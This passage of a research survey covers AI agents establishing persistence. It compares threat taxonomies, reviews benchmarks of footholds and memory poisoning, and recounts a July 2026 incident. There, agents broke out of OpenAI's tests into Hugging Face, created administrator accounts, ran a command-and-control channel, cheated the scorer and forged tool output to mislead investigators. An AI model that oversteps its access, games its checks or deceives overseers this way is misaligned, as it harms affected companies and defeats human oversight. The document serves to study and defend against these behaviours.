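Of the 25 techniques in the matrix, 4 have the label Full, 15 Partial, 2 Theoretical and 4 Proposed. All four Proposed techniques are in the Persistence column, so that column has the least evidence.

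That column has seven entries. Shutdown Resistance and Command and Control (running a network of compromised machines remotely) are Partial. Automated Capability Improvement, in which the agent does research to make itself more capable, is Theoretical. The Proposed entries are dormant backup copies that start when the main ones stop, adaptation to unusual hardware, agents organised into separate cells, and decoys aimed at the people trying to shut the agent down.

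Few of these are footholds that an agent leaves behind after a session. The backup copies are the clearest foothold. The column has no entry for an account, a scheduled job, an altered memory or an instruction file, so the nightly job doesn't fit any entry. The author defines persistence as continued operation despite attempts to stop or remove the agent, which is closer to resisting shutdown than to ATT&CK's meaning.

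The author acknowledges that many of the labels rest on evaluations a year or more old, so current models are probably more capable than the labels indicate. Most of the evidence also comes from controlled environments, often with the agent told to perform the behavior being tested, so a "Full" label mostly describes capability rather than propensity.

The events of July 2026 made parts of several entries out of date. The clearest case is the entry on containment, which is labelled Partial, with a note that there was no evidence of agents defeating complex, layered containment. OpenAI's agents completed this technique when they got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, though people may argue about how well layered the defences were. The entry on taking over other people's computers, also labelled Partial, cites earlier models' failure at complex attacks with several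 stages, a limitation that no longer holds. The label may still be right, because it refers to seizing machines to run copies of the agent, and the July intrusion had a different purpose. The note under Host Propagation that models struggle to run code on remote machines by themselves is also out of date, but the July events include no example of an agent spreading its own copies from host to host.

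The events of July changed less in the Persistence column. The author doubted that agents could organise in cells because groups of agents tend to suffer cascading failures. The agents' message board weakens that reason, but it was a shared board, not a hierarchy of separate cells. The plugins gave lasting control of one application, which is only part of a command network. The accounts of July described so far include no dormant copies or decoys. The agents left administrator accounts, plugins, usable keys and messages. Most of these have been in ATT&CK for years, but very few are in the matrix's Persistence column.

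### ATX-1 and agents without an attacker

The AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) is a small independent catalogue based on the objection that MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS both assume the attacker and target are separate. In ATT&CK a human attacks computers, and in ATLAS a human attacks AI. On this view, neither covers an agent that causes harm with no attacker present. The standard example is an agent with mailbox access that deletes messages without authorisation, even though the tool works as intended and nobody has broken in.

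The objection seems right for a misaligned agent, and the unauthorised nightly job has the same structure. It is weaker for a hijacked agent, which ATLAS describes well. It is also slightly overstated for ATLAS as a whole, since the Deploy AI Agent entry describes an attacker using an AI as a tool, although that attacker is still human.

The ten tactics in ATX-1 are classes of failure, whereas ATT&CK's tactics are an adversary's objectives. This means evaluators can use ATX-1 without guessing an agent's purpose. It also means ATX-1 has no Persistence tactic, and the ways an agent could establish a foothold are spread across several other tactics.

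The nightly job would count as Persistent Process Injection, which covers scheduled tasks and background processes that continue after the session. AEGIS Initiative places it under Resource Exhaustion and supports it with a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study from February 2026 in which 20 researchers documented 11 kinds of failure in live agents. One agent had set up monitoring tasks and scheduled checks that kept running after its session ended, without the operator's knowledge. The Resource Exhaustion heading emphasizes the computing time these tasks used, though a security team would probably care more about what they could access.

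Two other entries come from the Initiative's tests of its own add-on for Claude Code, which checks an agent's actions against rules. In one, the agent wrote to files that the computer or its development tools later run automatically. In the other, it changed the instruction file it would read at the start of its next session. The add-on treated both as ordinary file changes and allowed them. ATX-1 groups these entries under a tactic for actions whose real effect the rule-checker misidentifies. The entries are useful for test design because writing a file can produce either a finished report or a foothold, depending on what the environment does with the file afterwards.

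The Initiative's catalogue warrants caution because it pairs every technique with a remedy from the Initiative's own governance protocol, so it partly serves to promote a product. It is also unfinished in places, with two names for its ninth tactic. Finally, it rules out malicious intent from the start, whereas the loss-of-control matrix assumes it, and a tester who finds an unexplained login key usually doesn't know enough to make either assumption.

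### Three footholds in four catalogues

The table places the same three footholds in each catalogue. The entries for ATT&CK use the persistence list from July 2026.

| Foothold | ATT&CK | ATLAS | Loss-of-control matrix | ATX-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new account | Create Account, under Persistence | Nothing under Persistence. Establish Accounts comes under Resource Development. | No entry. Credential discovery, under Discovery, covers finding credentials but not creating an account. | The nearest heading is Authority Boundary Violation, if nobody authorised the account. |
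| An altered agent memory | No entry | Memory, a form of AI Agent Context Poisoning, under Persistence | No entry | Inject Persistent Agent Instructions, if the memory is a file of instructions that the agent loads |
| A note left for other agents | No entry | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning or LLM Prompt Self-Replication, both under Persistence, if an attacker is behind the note | No close match. Command and Control, under Persistence, involves a network of compromised machines. | Tribal Knowledge Transfer, under Cross-Agent Propagation, if another agent adopts the practice |

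The catalogues don't agree on any row. Accounts are perhaps the most surprising case, because MITRE publishes both ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATLAS lists Valid Accounts under Initial Access and Privilege Escalation, whereas ATT&CK also lists it under Persistence. This makes some sense if people use ATLAS as a companion to ATT&CK, but someone who used ATLAS alone to design a test of whether agents establish persistence would miss the 22 administrator accounts from July.

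Suppose that one run of an agent leaves all three footholds. The number of persistence techniques a team reports for that run depends on the taxonomy it uses. A team using ATT&CK reports one. A team using ATLAS reports none if the agent acted unprompted and the team applies the definitions strictly, or two if it ignores who was responsible. A team using the loss-of-control matrix reports none, as does a team using ATX-1, which has no persistence heading.

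Converting results from one catalogue to another only partly helps. MITRE's data for ATLAS links its Persistence tactic to the equivalent tactic in ATT&CK, but has no such link for any of the seven techniques in the first table. Two laboratories using different catalogues could therefore each report testing 80 per cent of "persistence techniques" without having run any of the same tests.

The evidence labels in the two taxonomies aren't equivalent either. "Realized" in ATLAS means that an attacker has used a technique, while "Full" in the loss-of-control matrix means that an agent has managed it. Tool poisoning, for example, can be Realized even if no agent has poisoned a tool. An agent may also be fully able to do something that no attacker has tried.

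The catalogues also differ on when the note for other agents counts as an instance. ATLAS requires only that the attacker plant the text, while the ATX-1 entry, Tribal Knowledge Transfer, describes a failure by the agent that adopts another's practice without checking it. If testers run one agent, read its files and stop, they can record a planted note but not a case of Tribal Knowledge Transfer, which requires a second agent to read the note and change what it does. A test with one session would therefore score every model zero on that entry.

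## What have tests of agents' persistence measured?

Researchers have mostly tested agent persistence in two ways. Some give an agent access to a computer and tell it to keep that access. The agent acts as an intruder and leaves accounts, services and scheduled jobs as footholds. Others plant text where an agent will read it, end the session, and check whether the text still affects what the agent does in a later one. Here the agent is the intruder's victim, and the planted text usually ends up in its memory or configuration.

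### Telling an agent to keep its access

CyberPersistBench, which Chen and colleagues at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in September 2026, tests only persistence. Each of its 203 tasks begins after a successful break-in, when the agent has a restricted account on the machine. The agent must use facilities already on the machine to keep a harmless test program running or keep a way of logging in. This design separates persistence from the skill of breaking in. In an end-to-end attack, an agent that never gets in scores zero for persistence, even if it might have been good at it.

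Chen and colleagues describe a task as

T = (c, e, g, V)

where c is what the agent's account may do, e is the state of the machine, g is the objective, and V is the list of checks. The agent sees c, e and g but not V. It knows that its original access will disappear, but not exactly how the evaluator will test what remains. The objective also requires the machine's legitimate services to keep working. The researchers wrote and checked a reference solution for every task, with help from AI coding tools, so a failure can't be due to an impossible task.

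The tasks use 46 mechanisms in seven categories, which the researchers matched to ATT&CK's persistence techniques.

| Category | Tasks | ATT&CK techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and authentication | 25 | Account Manipulation; Create Account |
| Services and background programs | 24 | Create or Modify System Process |
| Scheduled and event triggers | 27 | Scheduled Task/Job; Event Triggered Execution |
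| Loading at startup or login | 27 | Boot or Logon Autostart Execution; Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts |
| Application components | 46 | Server Software Component |
| Container and cluster management | 38 | Implant Internal Image; container versions of two techniques above |
| Hijacked program execution | 16 | Hijack Execution Flow, from version 17 of ATT&CK |

The tasks cover nine of the 22 techniques in the July 2026 list, or 41 per cent. This count leaves out the last row, whose technique is no longer under Persistence. None of the tasks involves an agent's memory or instruction file.

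When the agent finishes, the evaluator revokes the agent's original access, kills processes, restarts services and finally restarts or rebuilds the system. After each disruption, the test program must report a new random code, so the evaluator can't mistake an old log entry for a working foothold. The evaluator also traces which part of the system started the program. A background loop that the agent left running doesn't count, because the tasks require a foothold that the system itself will restart.

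The six levels are cumulative, so a foothold that fails level 2 can't get credit for level 5. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with percentages converted to whole tasks.

| Stage | What the evaluator checks | Tasks passed | Share of 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The agent has produced well-formed files, scripts or certificates | 152 | 74.9% |
| Level 2 | The operating system or application has registered them | 114 | 56.2% |
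| Level 3 | The foothold works under normal conditions | 98 | 48.3% |
| Level 4 | It works without the agent's original access | 94 | 46.3% |
| Level 5 | It recovers when services restart and processes die | 93 | 45.8% |
| Level 6 | It returns after a reboot, or after the container restarts or is new | 91 | 44.8% |
| Final result | The agent has also left the machine's legitimate services intact | 86 | 42.4% |

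### Most attempts fail before there is anything to survive

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 117 tasks, mostly because it couldn't set up a working foothold, which happened in 105 of them. It didn't produce valid files in 51 tasks, didn't get the system to register them in another 38, and registered a foothold that didn't work in 16. Of the 98 footholds that did work at level 3, 91 survived everything the evaluator did to them.

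Chen and colleagues emphasise the drop between levels 1 and 2, which ranges from 11.8 to 22.7 percentage points across the configurations they tested. Their explanation, which seems reasonable, is that models have seen a lot of code and can write a plausible configuration file from memory, whereas registering the file means working with a live system that may reject it because of permissions or context. But all five models, when run in the same harness, lost more tasks at level 1 than between levels 1 and 2, and a chart that starts at level 1 leaves out that first loss.

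A single pass mark would hide these differences. DeepSeek-V4-pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both reached level 6 in 40.9 per cent of tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-pro had produced valid files in 70.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.1 per cent, so more of DeepSeek-V4-pro's attempts failed between those two stages. DeepSeek-V4-pro then lost six more tasks for damaging something on the machine, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost one. Near misses matter most for forecasting. In 38 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid files but no registration. A modest improvement might turn those failures into successes, but a pass mark would group them with tasks in which the model wrote nothing usable.

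The integrity check suits a test of a competent intruder, who would not want to break a company's website and attract attention. But the level 6 figure is more useful for judging whether an agent leaves footholds, because a foothold that breaks the website still counts.

Success also depended on the kind of foothold. Averaged over the agents, the success rate was 40.0 to 47.5 per cent for accounts, services, application components and programs that load at startup, but only 19.2 per cent for scheduled and event triggers and 16.3 per cent for hijacked program execution. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do better when they get immediate feedback. A service starts or fails at once and writes a log entry, while a timer may do nothing until later. Running on Windows doesn't obviously explain the lower rates, since agents did well on the startup tasks, and 12 of those 27 also ran on Windows.

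The nightly job from the sales-report example belongs to the category with the 19.2 per cent rate, but a company's coding agent might not struggle to create one. The benchmark's agents had restricted accounts and had to work out what those accounts could do, whereas a company's coding agent often has the necessary rights already. Nor will an evaluator restart the company's server to check whether the job is still there.

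### Other agents, defences and networks

The next table compares the five models in the same harness. The defence columns cover the 128 tasks in which the researchers could switch on security controls, and the last column covers a separate set of 65 tasks that involve several machines.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 6 | Final result | Defences off | Defences on | Several machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
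| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 44.8% | 42.4% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.1% | 40.9% | 40.4% | 33.6% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 70.0% | 40.9% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 34.4% | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8% | 28.1% | 27.6% | 18.8% | 5.5% | 10.8% |

The defences are ordinary controls that the software already supports, such as refusing to install a program without a valid signature or limiting what a container cluster will run. They eliminated between 67 and 74 per cent of each model's successes. The drop in percentage points was much smaller for Kimi K2.6 than for DeepSeek-V4-pro because Kimi K2.6 had fewer successes to lose. Chen and colleagues found that agents tended to treat a policy refusal as an ordinary error and repeat the blocked command with small changes.

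This is good evidence that basic controls help, but they were fixed in advance, and no defender watched the machine or responded to what the agent did. Some of the successes with defences on came from agents that neutralised a control, so the 13.3 per cent figure includes footholds that were incompatible with the security policy.

In the tasks with several machines, the agent starts on one computer and has to leave footholds on others that it can't reach directly. DeepSeek-V4-pro ran its installation steps on at least one target in 67.7 per cent of tasks, but on all the targets in only 23.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19 tasks and GLM-5.2 in 18. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when a central management system controlled the targets, and GLM-5.2 did better when the agent had to work through a chain of intermediate machines. There were only 65 tasks, so these differences between layouts are based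 on small numbers.

### What does 42.4 per cent mean?

A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in any of three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 tasks, so its success rate per attempt was between 14.1 per cent (86 of 609 attempts), if it solved each of them exactly once, and 42.4 per cent, if it solved them every time. Best-of-three is a reasonable measure for an intruder who can try again unnoticed, but it overstates the agent's success if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

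Refusals complicate the comparison between harnesses. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, where its success rate rose to 44.8 per cent, the highest in the study. But that figure excludes 22 tasks in which the tool's safety policy blocked all three attempts. If those count as failures, the rate is 81 out of 203, or 39.9 per cent, which is lower than in the common harness. For Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, counting six excluded tasks as failures lowers the rate from 43.7 to 42.4 per cent. Excluding refusals is probably better for measuring what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, while including them is better for measuring what the product would do for an attacker.

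The rates also likely understate what current agents can do. Chen and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 turns, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. More turns and a better model would presumably raise the rates, though the study doesn't show by how much.

The prompt is the clearest limit on what the figure means, because it tells the agent that it is an "autonomous post-compromise operator" in an authorised exercise and must establish persistence on a named target. An agent that does so has followed its instructions, so the test measures only capability.

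### Persistence as one stage of a longer attack

Earlier tests measured persistence as one part of a larger ability. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests for self-replication, divided that ability into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there. The models it tested are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The division was still useful, because an agent might be able to start a copy of itself without being able to keep it running.

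More recent work measures whole intrusions. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. The agent begins with one address and tries to take over as much of the network as it can in 500 steps. The paper lists the attack techniques each network requires, and only one network requires persistence. Some machines in that network restart during the task, so the agent needs a way back in.

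OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best, succeeding in 31.7 per cent of the takeover tasks on average and in 43.9 per cent when scored on the best of three attempts. The 12-point gap gives some idea of how much best-of-three scoring might raise the scores in CyberPersistBench, where the single-attempt rate isn't available. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs that stopped because the model refused.

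Neither percentage is a good measure of persistence. The evaluator checks for marker files that the agent leaves on each machine to prove it got there, so an agent can score well by moving quickly, without ever needing to return to a machine. In the network with restarts, an agent that lost its foothold would probably reach fewer machines, but failing to break into those machines would lower its score in the same way. Liu and colleagues also saw agents regain a foothold after antivirus software had removed it. This is persistence in ATT&CK's sense, but the researchers sorted the agents' actions into seven categories based on ATT&CK's tactics, and none of the categories was for persistence.

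Chen and colleagues say that neither AgentCyberRange nor OCCULT, a 2025 framework for evaluating language models in offensive cyber operations, specifically tests whether footholds survive disruption. They are right about the scoring, but their claim slightly understates what AgentCyberRange covers, since machines do restart in one of its networks.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* measures a different kind of persistence, a worm's ability to keep copying itself to new machines. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released a worm driven by a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) into an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

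A successful copy shows that a new instance of the agent started on the machine, not that it would survive a reboot. The worm doesn't depend on any one machine, though. Its model runs on compromised computers with suitable graphics processors, which also do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. If a defender cleaned one machine, a neighbouring one could reinfect it. A copy that failed to restart would get no credit on CyberPersistBench, even though the worm would still be in the network. A test that examines machines one at a time can miss this kind of persistence.

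### Planting text for a later session

Tests of hijacked agents start with text supplied by someone else. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), AgentPoison showed in 2024 that an attacker who could write to the collection of documents an agent searches could succeed over 80 per cent of the time by altering less than 0.1 per cent of it. A year later, MINJA showed that an attacker could get harmful records into an agent's memory by only sending it queries. Newer tests assume even less access. The attacker often controls only a document or message that the agent happens to read.

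*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents and describes attacks on language models as a form of malware with seven stages, similar to ATT&CK's tactics. The persistence stage consists of poisoning an agent's memories and the documents it retrieves, neither of which CyberPersistBench contains.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, give perhaps the clearest account of how text planted in one session affects an agent's behaviour in a later one. They ran 486 cases on an agent similar to OpenClaw, with a memory, a file workspace, and tools for shopping, travel or finance. The agent first receives a hostile request and may save something as a result. The testers then end the session, discard the conversation and keep only the stored files and memories. In a new session, a user makes an ordinary request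 that doesn't mention the attack.

For the attack to work, the agent has to save the text, the text has to re-enter its context in the later session, and the agent has to act on it. If each rate counts only the cases that got through the previous step, then

end-to-end rate = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

Averaged over five models, the three rates were 77.4, 86.3 and 64.6 per cent, and the end-to-end rate was 41.9 per cent. (Multiplying the three averages gives a slightly higher number, because an average of products differs from a product of averages.)

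As in CyberPersistBench, models with similar overall rates can have different weaknesses. On the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 saved the hostile text in only 37.0 per cent of cases, but acted on it every time it came back. Llama-3.1-8B saved it in 96.3 per cent of cases, but acted on it only 39.6 per cent of the time when it came back. Their end-to-end rates were 34.6 and 28.4 per cent, respectively. Better rules about what to save would help GLM-5.1 more than Llama-3.1-8B, which already ignored most of the hostile text it saved.

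Text stored where the agent loads it automatically came back every time, while text the agent had to look up came back about half the time. This suggests that the instruction file a coding agent reads at the start of every session is a more dependable foothold than an entry in a large memory. Success also depended on what the attacker was trying to change. False facts took effect in 73.6 per cent of cases, changes to the agent's actions in 35.5 per cent, and changes to its preferences in 6.8 per cent.

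The write rate might be lower in the example of a stranger's comment in the report code than in this test. The test presents the hostile text as a request to the agent, and an agent has more reason to save what it takes to be a user's wishes than a remark it finds in a file.

### Rates that start counting late

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put false memories that an attacker might want an assistant to store into news articles, legal filings, code and other material. They tested six models on 700 of these pairings. They report in their summary that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. That range covers only cases in which the false memory was already stored and the system had retrieved it.

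When a separate program decided what Claude Sonnet 4.6 would remember, the attack stored a memory aimed at the agent's actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. For a related request in a later session, the system retrieved such a memory 94 per cent of the time, and the model acted on it in 60 per cent of those cases. Multiplying these three rates gives about 3 per cent, which agrees with the lowest end-to-end rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report. Across all six models, the end-to-end rate for actions ranged from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent when the later request was related to the planted memory, and didn't exceed 5 per cent when it was unrelated. For attacks on how the assistant converses, the range for related requests was 41.0 to 73.9 per cent.

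The 60 per cent rate shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave little protection once a false memory was in its context, while the 3 per cent rate is closer to the risk that its user faced from one hostile document. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns against quoting the study's conditional rate as if it were the overall one.

The storage rates also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories in a harness that imitated OpenAI's products, and fewer in those that imitated Anthropic's or Google's.

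The main result of *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is also a conditional rate. Among those of its 288 cases where the agent stored a hostile rule from outside material, the rule changed a later decision 59 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model. The first session makes storage easier than in ordinary work, because the task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a working convention, and the testers may follow up once if it doesn't.

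Their more useful finding is that an agent can follow an attacker's rule in a later session while appearing to work normally. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of expense payments. The testers remove the note, and a later user asks for a routine summary. The agent writes a complete, tidy summary that names the wrong company. In 55.7 per cent of the eligible cases, the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no sign of trouble in its recorded steps, so a tester who checked only whether it had finished the task would have passed it.

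### What happens over many sessions?

A two-session test can show that planted text outlasts the first session, but not how long it lasts. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 longer runs of up to 60 task sessions and compared five systems for managing an agent's memory. They usually added the hostile text once, to the result of a tool call in the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks.

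In the 93 runs that kept to one area of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the text took effect in at least one later session in 14.5 to 45.7 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers refined the wording for each system, the range rose to 30.1 to 71.0 per cent. The rate per session was lower. With the original wording, agents carried out the attacker's aim in 7.8 to 21.0 per cent of later sessions. A user who runs one session after reading a bad document faces a quite different risk from a user who runs thirty, so testers should state which risk they are measuring.

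Storage explained little of the difference between the systems. Four of the five stored the text in some form in about 98 per cent of runs or more. But Graphiti, which returns short statements about how things are related, retrieved it in only 33.4 per cent of later sessions, compared with 89.8 per cent for A-MEM, which searches notes of whole sessions. Finding hostile text in an agent's memory therefore doesn't show that the text will have much influence.

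Yang and colleagues use "persistence" more narrowly than ATT&CK does, to mean that a later session retrieves the poisoned entry from the original attack. They use "propagation" for cases where the agent has since written the hostile instruction into other entries, for example by acting on it and then saving a record of what it did. In A-MEM, about 40 per cent of the retrievals that contained the planted text included one of these later entries. Deleting the original entry would have left the later ones in place.

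The results also depended on what was already in memory. Letta had the highest rate per session with the refined wording, at 46.3 per cent. But when the researchers first filled the memory with around 50 harmless conversations and mixed several areas of work, the hostile text never took effect through Letta. With another system, Memora, it still took effect in 45.2 per cent of runs. Most tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory because this is simpler, but an assistant that someone has used for a year rarely has so little in memory.

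### A live agent and a clean comparison

Researchers usually write their own harness for these experiments. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) object that the failures are then partly caused by the harness, because its memory store and plugin loader are not the ones people use. They ran the real OpenClaw software and two related platforms, and simulated only the external Google services.

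Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected a live OpenClaw agent to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. They divided what the agent keeps between sessions into memory, skills, and identity files, which contain its standing instructions. They ran 12 harmful scenarios on each of four models, such as issuing an unjustified refund or deleting files, both with one of these three poisoned and with none poisoned. They planted the poisoned material in one session and triggered it in another, except when the attack was meant to work within a single conversation.

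This study is easier to interpret than most because it included clean runs, with nothing planted. In those runs, the agents still carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation in 24.6 per cent of cases on average. Poisoned memory raised the rate to 74.4 per cent, poisoned skills to 68.3 per cent and poisoned identity files to 64.3 per cent. The planted material therefore accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percentage points of these rates.

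These rates are less informative about how the material gets in, because the researchers planted it through a direct prompt or by installing a skill, and every installation counted as a success by definition. The agents did resist some changes to their identity files. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4 per cent of them, compared with 87.5 per cent of the false memories.

The researchers also told the agent to be careful about changing its own memory and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. This cut the average rate of hostile changes from 87.0 to 5.0 per cent, but it also stopped most legitimate ones. All four models had accepted every legitimate update before the instruction was added, and none accepted more than 13.2 per cent afterwards. The instruction gave some protection by making the agents reluctant to write to the files at all, but they had not learned to tell hostile changes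 from legitimate ones.

In all of these tests, the agent's reason for establishing a foothold comes from someone else, through either its instructions or planted text. The clean runs on OpenClaw are closest to ordinary use, but the researchers counted harmful actions in them, such as refunds and deletions, and did not look for accounts, jobs or altered files that the agent had left behind. The tests therefore don't show how often an agent that scores 42.4 per cent on CyberPersistBench would add a scheduled job unprompted while repairing a sales report.

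## Do agents leave footholds when nobody asked for one?

Agents have left unrequested footholds in at least two public incidents, both during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. One was the intrusion that began at OpenAI and reached Hugging Face, and the other happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In both cases the testers had told the agents to break into a practice target, so the work was offensive from the start, unlike repairing a sales report. But they had not asked the agents to create accounts elsewhere or leave anything for other agents.

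### From a note to an administrator account

In OpenAI's account, the agents' message board began in May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. The agent left a note on Artifactory, the shared package server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The board was already a foothold, because a note could influence another agent's run after its author's run had ended.

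Two weeks later, agents on an unrelated workload used login tokens exposed on the public internet to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed web requests for them. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this relay to the July intrusion. Deleting the agents' containers would not have removed the relay, because it ran on another company's computers.

Agents created more familiar footholds during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June, agents in one run obtained administrator rights over Artifactory, and one of them created the "persistent" user. (OpenAI's table of events lists two new administrator accounts, created nine minutes apart, but its main text mentions only one.) By 29 June, agents were running commands through plugins they had installed on the server.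 Their heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on 4 July.

The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service on 6 July. This cleanup was in effect an unplanned version of the disruptions in CyberPersistBench, and OpenAI does not report that any account or plugin survived it. But by the afternoon of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and had a new message board on the rebuilt server, this time with messages stored in folder names.

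Training may partly explain the quick recovery. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels between agents, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. This habit isn't a foothold, because it came from OpenAI's training and no agent left it behind. But rebuilding a server can't remove it, and an agent that can quickly make a new foothold has less need for an old one to survive.

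The agents also left things on the rebuilt server that could have long outlasted their runs. On 9 July they obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year, although later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. An agent also replaced a trusted container image in the server's cache with one of its own. OpenAI concludes that the agent did this so that its assigned target would start from the altered image, which would have let it complete the test. Any other workload that requested that image could also have received the altered one, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

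### What 1,200 agents left for one another

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

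They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI says that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours of the board's creation, agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

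OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that cheated answers would pass. The second explanation fits the timing better, since the agents could already produce the flags. On either account, the agents sought access to other computers as a way to get a passing score.

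The transcripts also contain perhaps the clearest example of something that kept working after the agent that made it had stopped. Some agents set up automatic trip-wires before submitting their work. When an agent submitted and its run ended, its trip-wire sent information about the scorer back to the message board. That agent could not benefit from the information, but others working on ExploitGym could.

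Agents also passed on work in a more ordinary way. The agent that started the main board gave a dossier of its research to a later agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which delegated parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that Wijk and colleagues could trace back to the successor. Notes on the board also survived container resets, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state.

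This investigation has important limits. OpenAI set its period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Claims about the administrator account and plugins in June, the events of 19 July and the clean-up therefore rest mostly on OpenAI's word. The investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say this lost nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

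Because the transcripts were long, Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. These readers made mistakes that took time to notice, and the investigators cannot rule out deception, since the same model had taken part in the attack. At least 96 of the transcripts also contain false tool output that the agents under investigation had deliberately produced, so a transcript might show one command when the computer had run another. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but anyone who wants to know what an agent left on a server should check the server as well as the transcript.

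### Remote control at Hugging Face

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets for its users. On 11 July, one agent installed a control script on some of them. Every five seconds, the script checked a public dataset for new commands, ran any it found and uploaded the results to the same dataset. OpenAI calls this a command-and-control channel. With it, agents did not have to break in again for each command, and other agents could use the results without accessing the workers. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence, similarly describes the workers as reusable infrastructure by that point.

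It is unclear whether the script would have returned after a worker restarted, which CyberPersistBench requires at its highest level. Other changes look more durable. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by the IT services firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), describes a "self-respawning fleet" across eleven machines in Hugging Face's container cluster. If somebody stopped part of the fleet, that part would presumably start again.

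The agents also used stolen credentials to enrol an outside computer in Hugging Face's private network. They could then reach internal code repositories from that computer. Rebuilding the infected workers would not necessarily have removed this access, since it depended on the network's list of enrolled devices and the key used to join the network.

Much of the agents' own equipment was short-lived. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a case study by a software company, notes that each new sandbox on the outside computer had a fresh identity and had to download its tools again. The agents still regained their position and found their control channels each time, partly because their programs and stolen data were on public services. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two public repositories used in this way, and its *Field Artifacts from the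 July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026) catalogues 547 objects in them. The company retrieved 510 of these objects, including four control systems, and other people could presumably have copied them too.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had removed the attacker's foothold from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack.

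### A key that another model found

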